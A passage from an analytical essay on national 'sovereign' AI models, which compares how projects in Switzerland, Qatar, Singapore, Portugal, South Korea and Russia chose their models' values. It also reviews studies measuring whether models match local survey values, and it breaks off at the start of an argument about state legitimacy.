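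Most of what companies sell as sovereignty is the first kind. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* covers products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI. These products give a country more say over its computing infrastructure, its data and the local use of models, but they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" its dependence on the seller. Countries also depend on chip suppliers, which none of the four kinds addresses. Switzerland, Qatar, Portugal and Singapore all trained their models on Nvidia hardware.

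### Why governments pay for them

The reasons developers and officials give are mostly about language and supply. In Portugal, the concern is that models tend to write Brazilian Portuguese, which is much more common online. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to correct this. One test sentence leaves out the word for "train", and the model has to choose between *comboios*, used in Portugal, and *trem*, used in Brazil. This tests which variety of Portuguese a model uses, so a model could pass whatever position its answers took on abortion.

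South Korea's reasons have more to do with supply. The government launched its national project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). In October 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the National Assembly that the project was meant to spread AI through industry and the public sector. He now hopes to bring the Korean models closer to the open-weight models used around the world, a more modest goal. The government also plans a separate programme for more advanced models, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Fear of losing access to foreign models has sped up work on a Korean model for defending critical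 infrastructure, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026).

The competition that decides which Korean teams get public money does not score values separately, although values do come up in the Korean debate, as the complaints about GPT-4's answer on Dokdo showed. In the round that ended in August 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and user ratings for 25, according to Ahn (2026) in the Korean news site iNews24. The user ratings included scores from a panel of 185 ordinary people, chosen by lot from about 1,400 applicants. The panel's scores were worth 10 points, and a vice-minister said they had not affected the outcome. Experts or panel members may have marked a model down for an answer they disliked, but judging by the published weights, a team could win with a model that calls Dokdo disputed.

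Qatar is the clearest exception. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists "alignment with national values" among the benefits of owning the whole system, along with control over data and the freedom to revise culturally sensitive parts without asking a supplier.

These reasons come mostly from engineers and science officials, who tend to emphasise what they can measure. The ministers who approve the funding may have other reasons. Still, if values were the main purpose, more of these projects would probably have a procedure for choosing those values.

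### Who chose the values

The table compares four national models with the localised ChatGPT that OpenAI is piloting in Estonia. South Korea is left out because it funds several competing teams rather than one model.

| Model | Who runs it | Text the project chose | Base model | What guided its values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Two federal universities and partners | All of it, in over 1,800 languages | Its own | A charter written by the project, then a survey |
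| Fanar 2.0 (Qatar) | A university research institute | Later training in Arabic and English | Google's Gemma 3 | Example answers, user logs and a cultural filter |
| SEA-LION v4.8 (Singapore) | AI Singapore | Later training in Southeast Asian languages and English | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | Example answers and a larger Nvidia model |
| AMALIA (Portugal) | Portuguese universities and research bodies | Later training, with European Portuguese from a web archive | EuroLLM-9B, a European model | Public datasets and answers from other models |
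| ChatGPT pilot (Estonia) | OpenAI | Local curricula | OpenAI's own | OpenAI's Model Spec |

Only the Swiss project wrote a national statement of values and trained its model on it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, argue that standard preference data reflects general qualities such as helpfulness and leaves out what a particular population cares about. They therefore wrote the Swiss AI Charter, 11 articles based on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Much of the charter, including the articles on accuracy and preventing harm, would suit any country, but other parts are recognisably Swiss. Under Article 7, for example, the model should prefer local solutions and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts", a political preference that Swiss people who want radical change might well object to.

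The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, about 88 percent of whom passed an attention check. Each read all 11 articles and said how far chatbots should follow them. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3 percent agreed, but few people would oppose a principle like respectful communication. The team didn't ask respondents to choose between two answers to a divisive question, where their values might have clashed. It also didn't survey a comparison group in another country, such as France, so the results can't show that the values are especially Swiss. When respondents ranked the articles by importance, the one on knowledge and reasoning came first by a wide margin, while collective decision-making, perhaps the most Swiss of them, was among the lower-ranked articles.

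To train Apertus on the charter, the team first needed questions where values matter. They used Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, to pick out prompts whose answers depend on ideology, and added more from public datasets. This gave 72,698 controversial prompts, about 16 percent of all the prompts in this stage. The classifier matched human labels 73 percent of the time. The human labellers were unanimous on only 52 percent of items, so the distinction between controversial and ordinary questions is somewhat unclear.

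Five models from Meta and Alibaba then wrote candidate answers, some of them while playing a character based on the charter, and Apertus added ten of its own. Qwen3-32B read the charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The team used the probability *p(k)* that Qwen gave to each rating *k* to calculate a finer score:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,p(k)$$

If Qwen gave a 60 percent probability to a 7 and 40 percent to an 8, the answer scored 7.4. The team also had Qwen compare the five highest-scoring answers in pairs. The reward for an answer *y* to a question *x* depended on how it compared with Apertus's own ten answers, *y*₁ to *y*₁₀:

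$$R_q(x,y) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\{R(x,y_j) \le R(x,y)\}$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. An answer that did at least as well as eight of the ten got a reward of 0.8, and training made highly rewarded answers more likely.

Swiss researchers wrote the values, but a Chinese model applied them. If a user asks about the 1989 crackdown in Beijing, the charter requires verified facts, and Qwen's scores determine which answer counts as most faithful to that requirement. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the judge by making good answers worse step by step and checking that the scores fell. But they also used Qwen3-32B to make the answers worse, and the test shows only whether the scores track quality, not whether they match a Swiss person's interpretation of the charter. There is no evidence that the judge's origin changed Apertus's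 answers. It would be worth repeating the scoring with a judge from another country to check whether it did.

Earlier training also exposed Apertus to influences that competed with the charter. Of the roughly 4.2 million example answers used before this stage, 226 concerned the charter, while almost 299,000 came from WildChat, the OpenAI conversations that shifted a Llama model's stance on immigration in the experiment by Bhatia and colleagues. However, the team's recommended system prompt for chatbots summarizes the charter, so chatbots that use the prompt have that summary in every conversation.

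In Qatar the values are more specific, and it is harder to tell who chose them. Fanar 2.0 has a separate filter, FanarGuard, which scores each answer from 1 to 5 on both harmlessness and cultural alignment. Abbas and colleagues give examples of answers that are safe but culturally misaligned. In one example, a user asks whether to keep away from parents who disapprove of their lifestyle, and the model replies that it is fine to set boundaries. Another answer calls consensual sex before marriage a personal choice, and a third gives a recipe for Caribbean cake soaked in rum.

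Abbas and colleagues trained the filter on 468,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs. For the cultural examples, they had some models generate text and others judge it, using norms that came from "regional sensitivities" and from how people used Fanar. They don't mention a charter or a public survey. Human annotators rated a separate set of 1,448 answers to test the filter. Their agreement with each other was only 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, so people evidently differ about what counts as culturally aligned even when they all know the culture.

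The Swiss team published its principles and asked the public about them, but kept most of them so general that few people could disagree. The Qatari labels, by contrast, favor one side on questions that divide families, and were made with less public involvement. But whoever deploys the filter can set the required cultural score separately from the safety score, which community customization would need. A hospital could then require a low cultural score while a religious school required a high one.

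In SEA-LION, the closest thing to a value authority is a model made by Nvidia. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the AI Singapore team's technical report, the new model learned partly from example answers and partly from a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The smaller model wrote answers, and training moved it towards the larger model's choices for each word fragment. The team then merged the result with Nvidia's own finished models. This method passes on skill efficiently, but it also passes on whatever else is in the larger model's choices. The team neither had nor claimed to have a value charter, since its aim was better performance in languages such as Burmese and Tamil. Its tests do cover culture, including one that checks whether a model recognises culturally inappropriate requests.

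Portugal's model, AMALIA, has even more mixed origins. Simplício and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 wrote the best European Portuguese of any open model, so they used it to write many of their Portuguese example answers. For safety, they used Alibaba's Qwen3Guard to flag unsafe or controversial prompts and DeepSeek to generate more examples in English. These two safety sets made up less than 1 percent of the fine-tuning text, but probably had a larger influence on how AMALIA handles sensitive subjects. The team then used an off-the-shelf grading model to select the best and worst of AMALIA's own answers for preference training. They also added a safety dataset for the Portuguese cultural context. Nobody seems to have deliberately chosen AMALIA's values, which came from several countries.

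### Why most projects borrow a base model

Pretraining from scratch costs far more than adapting an existing model. The rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter and token gives a rough comparison between the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters and saw 15 trillion tokens, and Fanar 2.0, for which the Qatari team gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model another 120 billion tokens:

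$$\frac{6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12})}{6 \times (27 \times 10^{9}) \times (120 \times 10^{9})} \approx 324$$

Apertus therefore needed over 300 times as much computation. Switzerland could manage this because it has a national supercomputer. The Apertus team used up to 4,096 of its processors at once, whereas the Qatari team had 256 processors.

By the same rule, the additional pretraining for Fanar 2.0 took less than half as much computation as Fanar Star, the earlier model that Qatar trained from scratch, although the new model has almost four times as many parameters. Dropping its own base model was a sensible use of Qatar's limited resources, but it means that the claim that Fanar 2.0 has "no dependency on external AI providers" needs qualifying. The claim is reasonable if it means that Google can't switch Fanar off, but wrong if it means that the model owes nothing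 to Google, whose engineers chose most of the text it was trained on.

Borrowing a base model also limits control over how the model processes language. A model reads text through a tokenizer, a program that cuts it into word fragments. Nvidia's tokenizer handles Southeast Asian scripts poorly, cutting Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many pieces as SEA-LION's previous tokenizer did. A Khmer document therefore takes up about five times as much of the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. AI Singapore could train the model on as much Tamil as it liked, but it kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which suits English better, because replacing it would have meant changing the parameters attached to it.

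A project can at least change the company that supplies its base model. Earlier versions of SEA-LION v4 started from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another Southeast Asian model. By September 2026 AI Singapore had switched to Nvidia. Being able to switch makes the project much less dependent on any one company. However, if a project has no written values, the values its model inherits may change with the base model. A Vietnamese user could get different opinions from an updated SEA-LION, even though nobody in Singapore decided to change them.

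Portugal's dependence is milder than it looks, because EuroLLM is a European model and at least two AMALIA authors also worked on EuroLLM's larger successor. Portugal can therefore join the work on the models it borrows, instead of relying on whatever a foreign company decides to publish.

Russia shows how far a country can separate control of the base model from other kinds of control. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro on Alibaba's Qwen, as T-Bank did with T-Pro and MTS did with models in its Cotype family. Those releases are at least a year old, and the companies' current models may differ. But Russia has few alternatives of its own, and Kuteynikov and Popovets describe its layer of foundation models as "rather thin".

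The new law allows a "national" model, but not a "sovereign" one, to start from an openly licensed foreign model such as Qwen. In November 2026 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said he expected Russia to register at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027, according to the Russian magazine Profile (2026). He wants them to have priority in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure.

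A Russian pupil could then get help with history homework from a model that Alibaba trained to meet Chinese requirements and that a Russian institute later tested for Russian ones. The Russian test would presumably catch a wrong answer about the Great Patriotic War. The institute would have much less reason to check for a Chinese answer about Taiwan, particularly since Moscow agrees with Beijing on that issue. Experiments could measure how much of the original training still shows after the Russian company trains the model further.

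A company that builds on another's published weights is less immediately dependent than one that rents a model over the internet. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Yandex would keep its existing copies and everything it had added to them. But it would lose the next version, and the field moves so fast that a base model loses much of its value within a year. Chinese companies could therefore put pressure on Russian ones by publishing less.

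### When the foreign developer does the adapting

A country can ask a foreign developer to adapt its base model for the country, instead of adapting the model itself. OpenAI launched a programme for this, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025 and aimed to agree 10 projects in the first phase. It promised AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country", but it was still unclear how far it would customise ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).

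OpenAI is fairly frank about whose interests the programme serves. Its three principles, set out in an OpenAI document on security, are to maintain OpenAI's technological lead, to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A partner country may get excellent service on these terms, but it won't be independent of its supplier. OpenAI nevertheless uses the word sovereign, writing in 2026 that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us" because few of them could build a leading model from scratch. It is right that few could, as South Korea showed when it had to lower its target.

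OpenAI has two sets of limits on localisation, one of which applies wherever its models run. Under that set, OpenAI won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used to manipulate people, exclude groups or weaken participation in civic life. It also promises to protect users' privacy.

The other layer covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In it, OpenAI promises that localisation won't alter the balance of facts, and that it will tell users what it has added and what it has left out because of a law. Suppose an education ministry uses OpenAI's programming interface to build a history tutor. A tutor that helped the police to find dissident teachers would clearly break the general rules. But if it told 14-year-olds only good things about the president, the promise about facts wouldn't apply,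 because the ministry would be offering the product. OpenAI would have to decide whether this amounted to manipulation.

The same distinction could matter in the Emirates, where OpenAI was reportedly working with the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, according to eWeek. It would be hard for a chatbot to follow a political line that suits the monarchy without changing the balance of facts it presents. OpenAI has promised not to make such a change if it offers the local version as ChatGPT, but the promise leaves more room for one if G42 offers its own product built on OpenAI's models.

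For both Apertus and the localised ChatGPT, the developer's staff wrote the values and consulted a limited number of people. The models differ in what someone who disagrees with those values can do. The Swiss team has published Apertus's weights, training code and charter, so a group that dislikes Article 7 of the charter can rewrite it and retrain the model, if it can get the computing power. An Estonian school that dislikes part of the Model Spec can ask OpenAI to change it, or can stop using ChatGPT.

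A country that fully controls a model still doesn't control which model people use. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects Korean companies and public bodies to choose the most capable Korean model over the national foundation model once both exist. He was comparing two Korean programmes, but people can make the same choice between a national model and a foreign one. When a student in Zurich opens ChatGPT because it is better at physics, the answers follow OpenAI's Model Spec, not the Swiss charter.

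## Whether local models express local values

Most national projects have let borrowed base models, example answers and grading models largely determine their models' values. The finished models could still share the values of the people who use them. Researchers can check this by asking models and people the same questions, although the results depend heavily on how they ask.

### Comparing a model with a population

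Researchers usually start with a survey such as the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries questions such as how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. They ask a model the same question many times, count how often it gives each answer, and measure how far its answers are from those of a country's population.

One common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of shifting that would turn one set of answers into the other. Shifting an answer from 1 to 10 costs nine times as much as shifting it from 9 to 10. On a ten-point scale the formula is

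$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9} |F_P(k)-F_M(k)|$$

Here *F*ₚ(*k*) is the share of people who answer *k* or lower, and *F*ₘ(*k*) is the same share for the model. The result is 0 if the two sets of answers match and 1 if all the people are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) gives the example of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Their answers about God covered the whole scale, and 37 percent chose 10. When the researchers asked the Polish model Bielik to answer as such a man, it chose 5 about 90 percent of the time, so its distance from the men's answers was 0.365.

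The measure can give the same score to models that answer very differently. If half of a population answers 1 and the other half answers 10, a model that always answers 5 and a model that always answers 10 are both at a distance of 0.5, though the first gives a middle answer and the second matches the devout half. Checking one question at a time can also miss how opinions go together. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) therefore adds a test of whether a model reproduces patterns such as people who say A also tending to say B.

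Researchers can also compare a model with individuals. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) put 47 value questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and compared each model's most frequent answers with those of about 50,000 respondents in 30 countries. A person's score on a question is 1 minus the gap between the two answers as a fraction of the number of options. If the person chooses 5 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 3, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. This favours models that stay near the middle, because a middle answer is never very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.745, and was one of two models that tended to pick the midpoint.

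In a forced-choice test, the model cannot choose a midpoint. It reads a short scenario and must pick between two reasonable actions, such as following a supervisor's order or objecting to it. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it picks, say, the more independent action. These scenarios are closer to what people ask chatbots about, but usually no population has answered them, so the model can only be compared with other models.

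### How wording and language change the result

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how steady the answers are. They used ten survey questions that political scientists use to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from a concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project answered under 30 versions of the instructions, some neutral, some friendly and some combative. For each model *m* and question *q*, the researchers calculated a ratio of noise to signal:

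$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The ratio's numerator adds up how much one model's answers vary when the researchers repeat a question and when they change its wording. The denominator is how much the models differ from one another. If the ratio is above 1, a single round of questions can't reliably distinguish the model from the average model. That happened in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between actual countries, while one small Qwen model hardly moved.

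The ratio can be high because a model is inconsistent or because all the models are similar, and both probably contributed here. Every model the researchers could place on the map, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half.

Questionnaires written for people may not suit models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a study by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff that gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, but the models tended to agree with both. Much of what looks like a model's personality or values in these answers may therefore be a tendency to agree regardless of content.

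Changing the language of a prompt can change a model's answers too, partly because of state media in the training text. But the model doesn't necessarily take on the values of the people who speak that language. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with surveys. The judgements varied by language, but not in a way that preserved the diversity the surveys found among populations.

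Studies that ask each question only once are therefore weak evidence. *Mirroring Cultural Dominance* (2025) compared an American, a Chinese, a Russian and an Emirati model with survey populations, which is the right comparison for sovereign models. But it recorded only one answer per question, according to Didenko and colleagues.

### What home-grown models know about home

A model can know a country's customs without sharing its people's values, and the best-known study of sovereign models mainly tested knowledge. Chae and colleagues tested ten models in October 2025. Eight came from France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden, and two American models, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3, served as a baseline. The models took multiple-choice exams in six languages. Each exam had 100 to 227 questions about the corresponding country, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams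 and civil service exams. Native speakers then rated, from 1 to 5, the models' answers to questions about local manners, without knowing which model had written them.

Where a country had two home-grown models, the table shows the larger one. The Swedish model was tested on the Norwegian exam because its makers had built it for the Nordic languages.

| Language | Home-grown model | Its exam score (%) | GPT-4o's exam score (%) | Llama 3's exam score (%) | Native speakers' rating, home-grown | Native speakers' rating, GPT-4o |
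|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85 | 82 | 46 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95 | 98 | 82 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72 | 88 | 38 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Thai | Typhoon | 46 | 73 | 47 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Norwegian | Nordic Llama 3 | 61 | 95 | 62 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Only China's model beat GPT-4o on its own country's exam, but native speakers still preferred GPT-4o's advice on Chinese manners. The Thai and Swedish models did much worse than GPT-4o and scored below foreign models closer to their size. Alibaba's smallest Qwen model scored 48 percent on the Thai exam, slightly more than Typhoon, the Thai model. On Norwegian manners, raters gave a small Korean model 3.1 and the Nordic model 1.8.

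Size explains a lot of this, since GPT-4o is far larger than Typhoon and the Nordic model, which have 8 billion parameters each. A fairer comparison is with Llama 3, which both were built on. Each scored about a point below Llama 3 on its home exam. With so few questions, that gap is too small to matter, but the lack of improvement suggests that the extra local training added little knowledge. The training did help Typhoon's Thai, which raters scored 3.0 for fluency, against 1.0 for Llama 3. But the raters found Llama 3's clumsy answers a slightly better match for Thai norms.

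Home-grown models had some successes. When the models continued a passage from a well-known Korean novel, raters scored HyperClovaX 4.7 and GPT-4o 4.3 for fit with Korean society. But the study had only 15 raters for all six languages, so one person's taste could account for a difference of a few tenths. The study also found that many home-grown models were easier to trick into harmful answers than leading foreign ones.

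These results don't show whose values the models have. One Korean question is which of four festivals was not a major holiday under the Joseon dynasty, and someone who dislikes all four can answer it. The ratings come closer to measuring values, since a rater may mark down advice that would embarrass a guest in Bangkok. But giving good advice on how to behave among Thais still mostly takes knowledge, so a model could get full marks and then tell a Thai user that obeying her parents is old-fashioned.

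The gap between knowledge and values also affects how developers should train local models. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on English text with Japanese moral norms did better on Japanese morality than one trained on Japanese text with Western norms. A government that only adds text in its own language may get a more fluent model with much the same values.

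### Whether models agree with people at home

To test agreement directly, Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three models with survey answers on the importance of God. Google's Gemma came from the United States, Bielik from Poland and a small Qwen model from China. The latest survey wave did not cover Poland, so Slovakia stood in for it. The researchers described 63 kinds of people by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model to answer 100 times as each of them. A lower number means a better fit:

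| Model | Chinese respondents | Slovak respondents | American respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model matched its home population better than the other models did, and Qwen, the Chinese model, matched Chinese respondents worst of all. More than half of the Chinese respondents said that God was not at all important to them, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 on their behalf.

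The test uses only one question and small models. The researchers also told the models whom to imitate, so the test measures a model's picture of Chinese people more than its own opinion of religion. The paper's account of Gemma is also inconsistent. It describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly everyone, but a constant 7 would put Gemma at least 0.46 from the Chinese respondents, whose average answer was 2.8. Qwen's poor result is consistent with the answers the paper describes, so it is probably more reliable.

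The researchers then trained Bielik on survey answers from the five groups it fitted worst, all of them American, leaving out every question about religion. The distance for those groups on the question about God fell by 16.8 percent. But the worst-fitting groups were now elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans. Adapting a model to one population can evidently make it worse for another, so countries that share a base model have a reason to keep separate versions.

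Other evidence suggests that models do reflect their home culture. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models, each working in its home language, with Hofstede's scores, which rate national cultures on dimensions such as individualism. On average, each country's models were close to the home culture. However, the Chinese average hid a difference between two models. Qwen matched the Chinese scores on every dimension, while DeepSeek did not, possibly because its developer had international users in mind.

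Having a European developer made little difference to how much a model agreed with Europeans. Wightman and colleagues tested models from the French company Mistral, which scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on this measure. Mistral Medium tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for the lowest score, slightly below the two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models tended to agree with the same groups. On average they agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians. They also agreed more with educated and financially comfortable people than with others, and less with Muslims than with any other social group in the study.

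The mismatch can be larger outside Europe. Jeripity Venkata (2026) compared personal advice from three American models with local survey values and found large gaps for Nigeria and India. For Japan, the error went in the opposite direction, with advice that assumed people were more collectivist than Japanese surveys show. A developer that adapts a model to a stereotype of a country can therefore also misrepresent its people's values.

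A model doesn't necessarily need a local developer to fit local values better. Tao and colleagues, whose work Czolgowski and Iyasele cite, told GPT models to answer as someone from a particular country. In later versions, this brought the answers closer to the survey results for 71 to 81 percent of countries, though some of the Western slant remained. Adding a one-sentence instruction is much cheaper than building a national model, but someone has to include it in the prompt.

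### Everyday dilemmas: a weak link with origin

The GYROval benchmark, which Didenko and colleagues released in September 2026, compares more models using forced choices. Its 224 scenarios cover seven topics, including family, work and science. One of its two axes runs from obedience to "emancipative" values such as personal choice and equality, and the other runs from sacred to secular. In each scenario the model gives advice, carries out a task as an agent, chooses on someone's behalf, or judges what another person has done. Twenty models answered each scenario at least 30 times in English, and 11 of them also answered in Russian.

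The researchers wanted to know whether the models would stay in the same order when the conditions changed. They used Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement between rankings, which is 1 if all the rankings are the same and averages 1/*m* for *m* random ones. Because that baseline depends on *m*, it is easier to compare the results after converting *W* to an average correlation between pairs of rankings:

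$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

For the four roles on the emancipative axis, *W* was 0.740, so the average correlation was (4 × 0.740 − 1)/3 = 0.65. A correlation of 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

| What changed | Obedient–emancipative | Sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|
| The model's role | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| The topic | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| English or Russian | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| How much randomness the settings allow | 0.97 | 0.99 |

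All of these correlations are better than chance. Those for topic look low partly because each topic has its own scenarios, so even a perfectly stable order would not give a correlation of 1. On the sacred–secular axis, it would give at most about 0.44, and the observed correlation was 0.41. Role had a real effect, since the correlation was only 0.35 out of a possible 0.56.

The highest and lowest ranked models changed rank least between roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while the Russian model T-Lite ranged from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis. Scores varied more than rankings. On average, models took the emancipative or secular side 80 percent of the time when judging someone else's conduct, but only 57 percent when acting as an agent. A values test like the one Russia plans could miss this difference if it covers only a model's stated opinions.

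The paper compares models by country of origin only in how much the language of the prompt affects their answers, and it found no link between the two. Switching to Russian moved most models slightly towards the emancipative side, and the models that shifted most included both Russian and Chinese ones. But the paper's published scores allow a rough comparison of values by country. On average, the nine American models and the seven distinct Russian models chose the emancipative or secular side 66 percent of the time, and the two Chinese models 65 percent. Both the highest and lowest scores came from American models, with 84 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 55 percent for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Knowing a model's developer would therefore help much more in predicting its score than knowing its country.

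These averages combine both axes, so they could hide differences that cancel out. Some Russian companies have also built models on Qwen, which would make national differences smaller. In at least 129 of the benchmark's scenarios, the emancipative or secular action was the second option, and the order stayed fixed in the main test, so any model with a slight preference for second options would look more liberal than it is. A pilot test found no substantial effect of order, but its details are missing from the records.

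GYROval also includes no human answers, so it can show that GigaChat and GPT-5 choose differently, but not which of them a Russian family would agree with.

### Political figures: a clearer link

A model's origin shows much more when it writes about politics. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in prompts that did not mention values. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how favourable the writer seemed towards the person. The researchers labelled each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each label.

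Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with minority groups, equality and human rights. Russian models were more favourable to people who supported the Soviet Union or Russia, nationalisation and traditional morality. Two models made for Arabic speakers, Jais and Silma, were furthest from the rest, at the conservative and nationalist end. The gap was especially clear between Chinese models writing in Chinese and American models writing in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This fits the results of censorship tests on Chinese models.

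Models from the same country also differed clearly. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while xAI's Grok was friendlier to supporters of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's leaned towards central planning and Alibaba's towards sustainability and disadvantaged groups, perhaps because Baidu mainly serves the Chinese market and Alibaba wants customers abroad.

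The title is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers did not survey the models' creators, and they say they did not try to identify causes. Models from one country may resemble each other because of their engineers' views, the available text, the law, or what customers want. The study also included no survey of the public, so a Chinese model's favourable treatment of Chinese leaders could reflect the opinions of Chinese people, the government's requirements, or both.

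This result and GYROval's are consistent if a model's origin matters mainly for political subjects. A developer in Moscow has strong reasons to care how its model describes Putin, but few to care whether it tells an employee to question a manager. But the methods and models differ too much to be sure. The descriptions came from 2024 models, and testing the same current models on both political and everyday questions would give a clearer answer.

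### How much a country explains

All of these comparisons assume that a country has values that a model could match. Suppose 60 percent of people in one country answer yes to a question, and 40 percent do in another country of equal size. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the share of the variance that lies between the countries is

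$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6-0.5)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.4-0.5)^2}{0.25} = \frac{0.01}{0.25} = 4\%$$

The other 96 percent is disagreement among people who live in the same country. If each country's model gives the majority's answer, 40 percent of that country's residents disagree with it. If both countries shared a single model, half of all the people would disagree with its answer, whichever it gave. Two local models therefore help only 10 people in every 100. National differences have to be very large before country explains most of the variance. If 90 percent say yes in one country and 10 percent in the other, country explains 64 percent of the variance, and only one resident in ten disagrees with the local model.

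Real differences are usually closer to the first case. Psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, as Wightman and colleagues note. Even the question about God, which Czolgowski and Iyasele chose because countries differ so much on it, leaves most of the variance within countries. The average answers were 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States, with standard deviations of about 2.5, 3.3 and 3.4. Giving the three countries equal weight, the variance between them is about 3.1 and the average variance within them about 9.6:

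$$\frac{3.1}{3.1+9.6} \approx 24\%$$

This is six times the share in the 60–40 example, but three quarters of the disagreement is still among compatriots.

Countries do matter, though. In a 2021 paper, Akaliyski and colleagues argue that nations shape values more than shared religions or social groups within countries do. The European results partly support this. Sweden and Bulgaria differed more in their agreement with the models than any two groups within a single social category, such as rich and poor or Protestant and Muslim. The gaps between countries hardly shrank when the researchers adjusted every country to the same social mix, so the difference was not a side effect of, for example, Sweden having more graduates.

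But even country, the best single label, predicts little about an individual. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7 to 28 percent of the variation in how well people agreed with it, about as much as education, religion, income and 12 other social characteristics together. Country and all 15 characteristics combined left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model. These figures concern people's agreement with a model, so they measure only indirectly how values vary. They still suggest that a model for a smaller group, such as religious pensioners in Bulgaria, would also serve people who disagree a good deal with each other.

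A model that gives only one answer would serve such a divided country badly. Earlier work by Didenko and colleagues found that YandexGPT and GigaChat chose individualist actions in some scenarios and collectivist ones in others. Averaging their scores across scenarios would make them look moderate. But if Russian society contains two distinct value cultures, as the economist Alexander Auzan argues, this mix may represent Russia better than moderate answers in every scenario would.

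The case for national models also depends on the topic. For most of the models that Wightman and colleagues tested, country mattered less on 21 questions about personal values, such as loyalty or adventure, than on the full set, which included political opinions. The researchers suggest that the broader questions also reflect a country's political climate and media. National differences are large on topics such as religion, homosexuality and abortion. On homosexuality, most of the models either refused to answer or supported equal rights, and Nguyen and Ahmad found that one Llama model refused every question about homosexuality and abortion. A local model could differ most from a foreign one on such topics, but surveys of models are least able to measure the difference there.

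## Whether a state may choose the values of its residents' models

A national model can fit many residents badly and still be legitimate, just as a tax can bind people who voted against it. So a state might have the right to choose a model's values even if it chooses poorly. The argument for that right has four steps:

1. Peoples may govern themselves.
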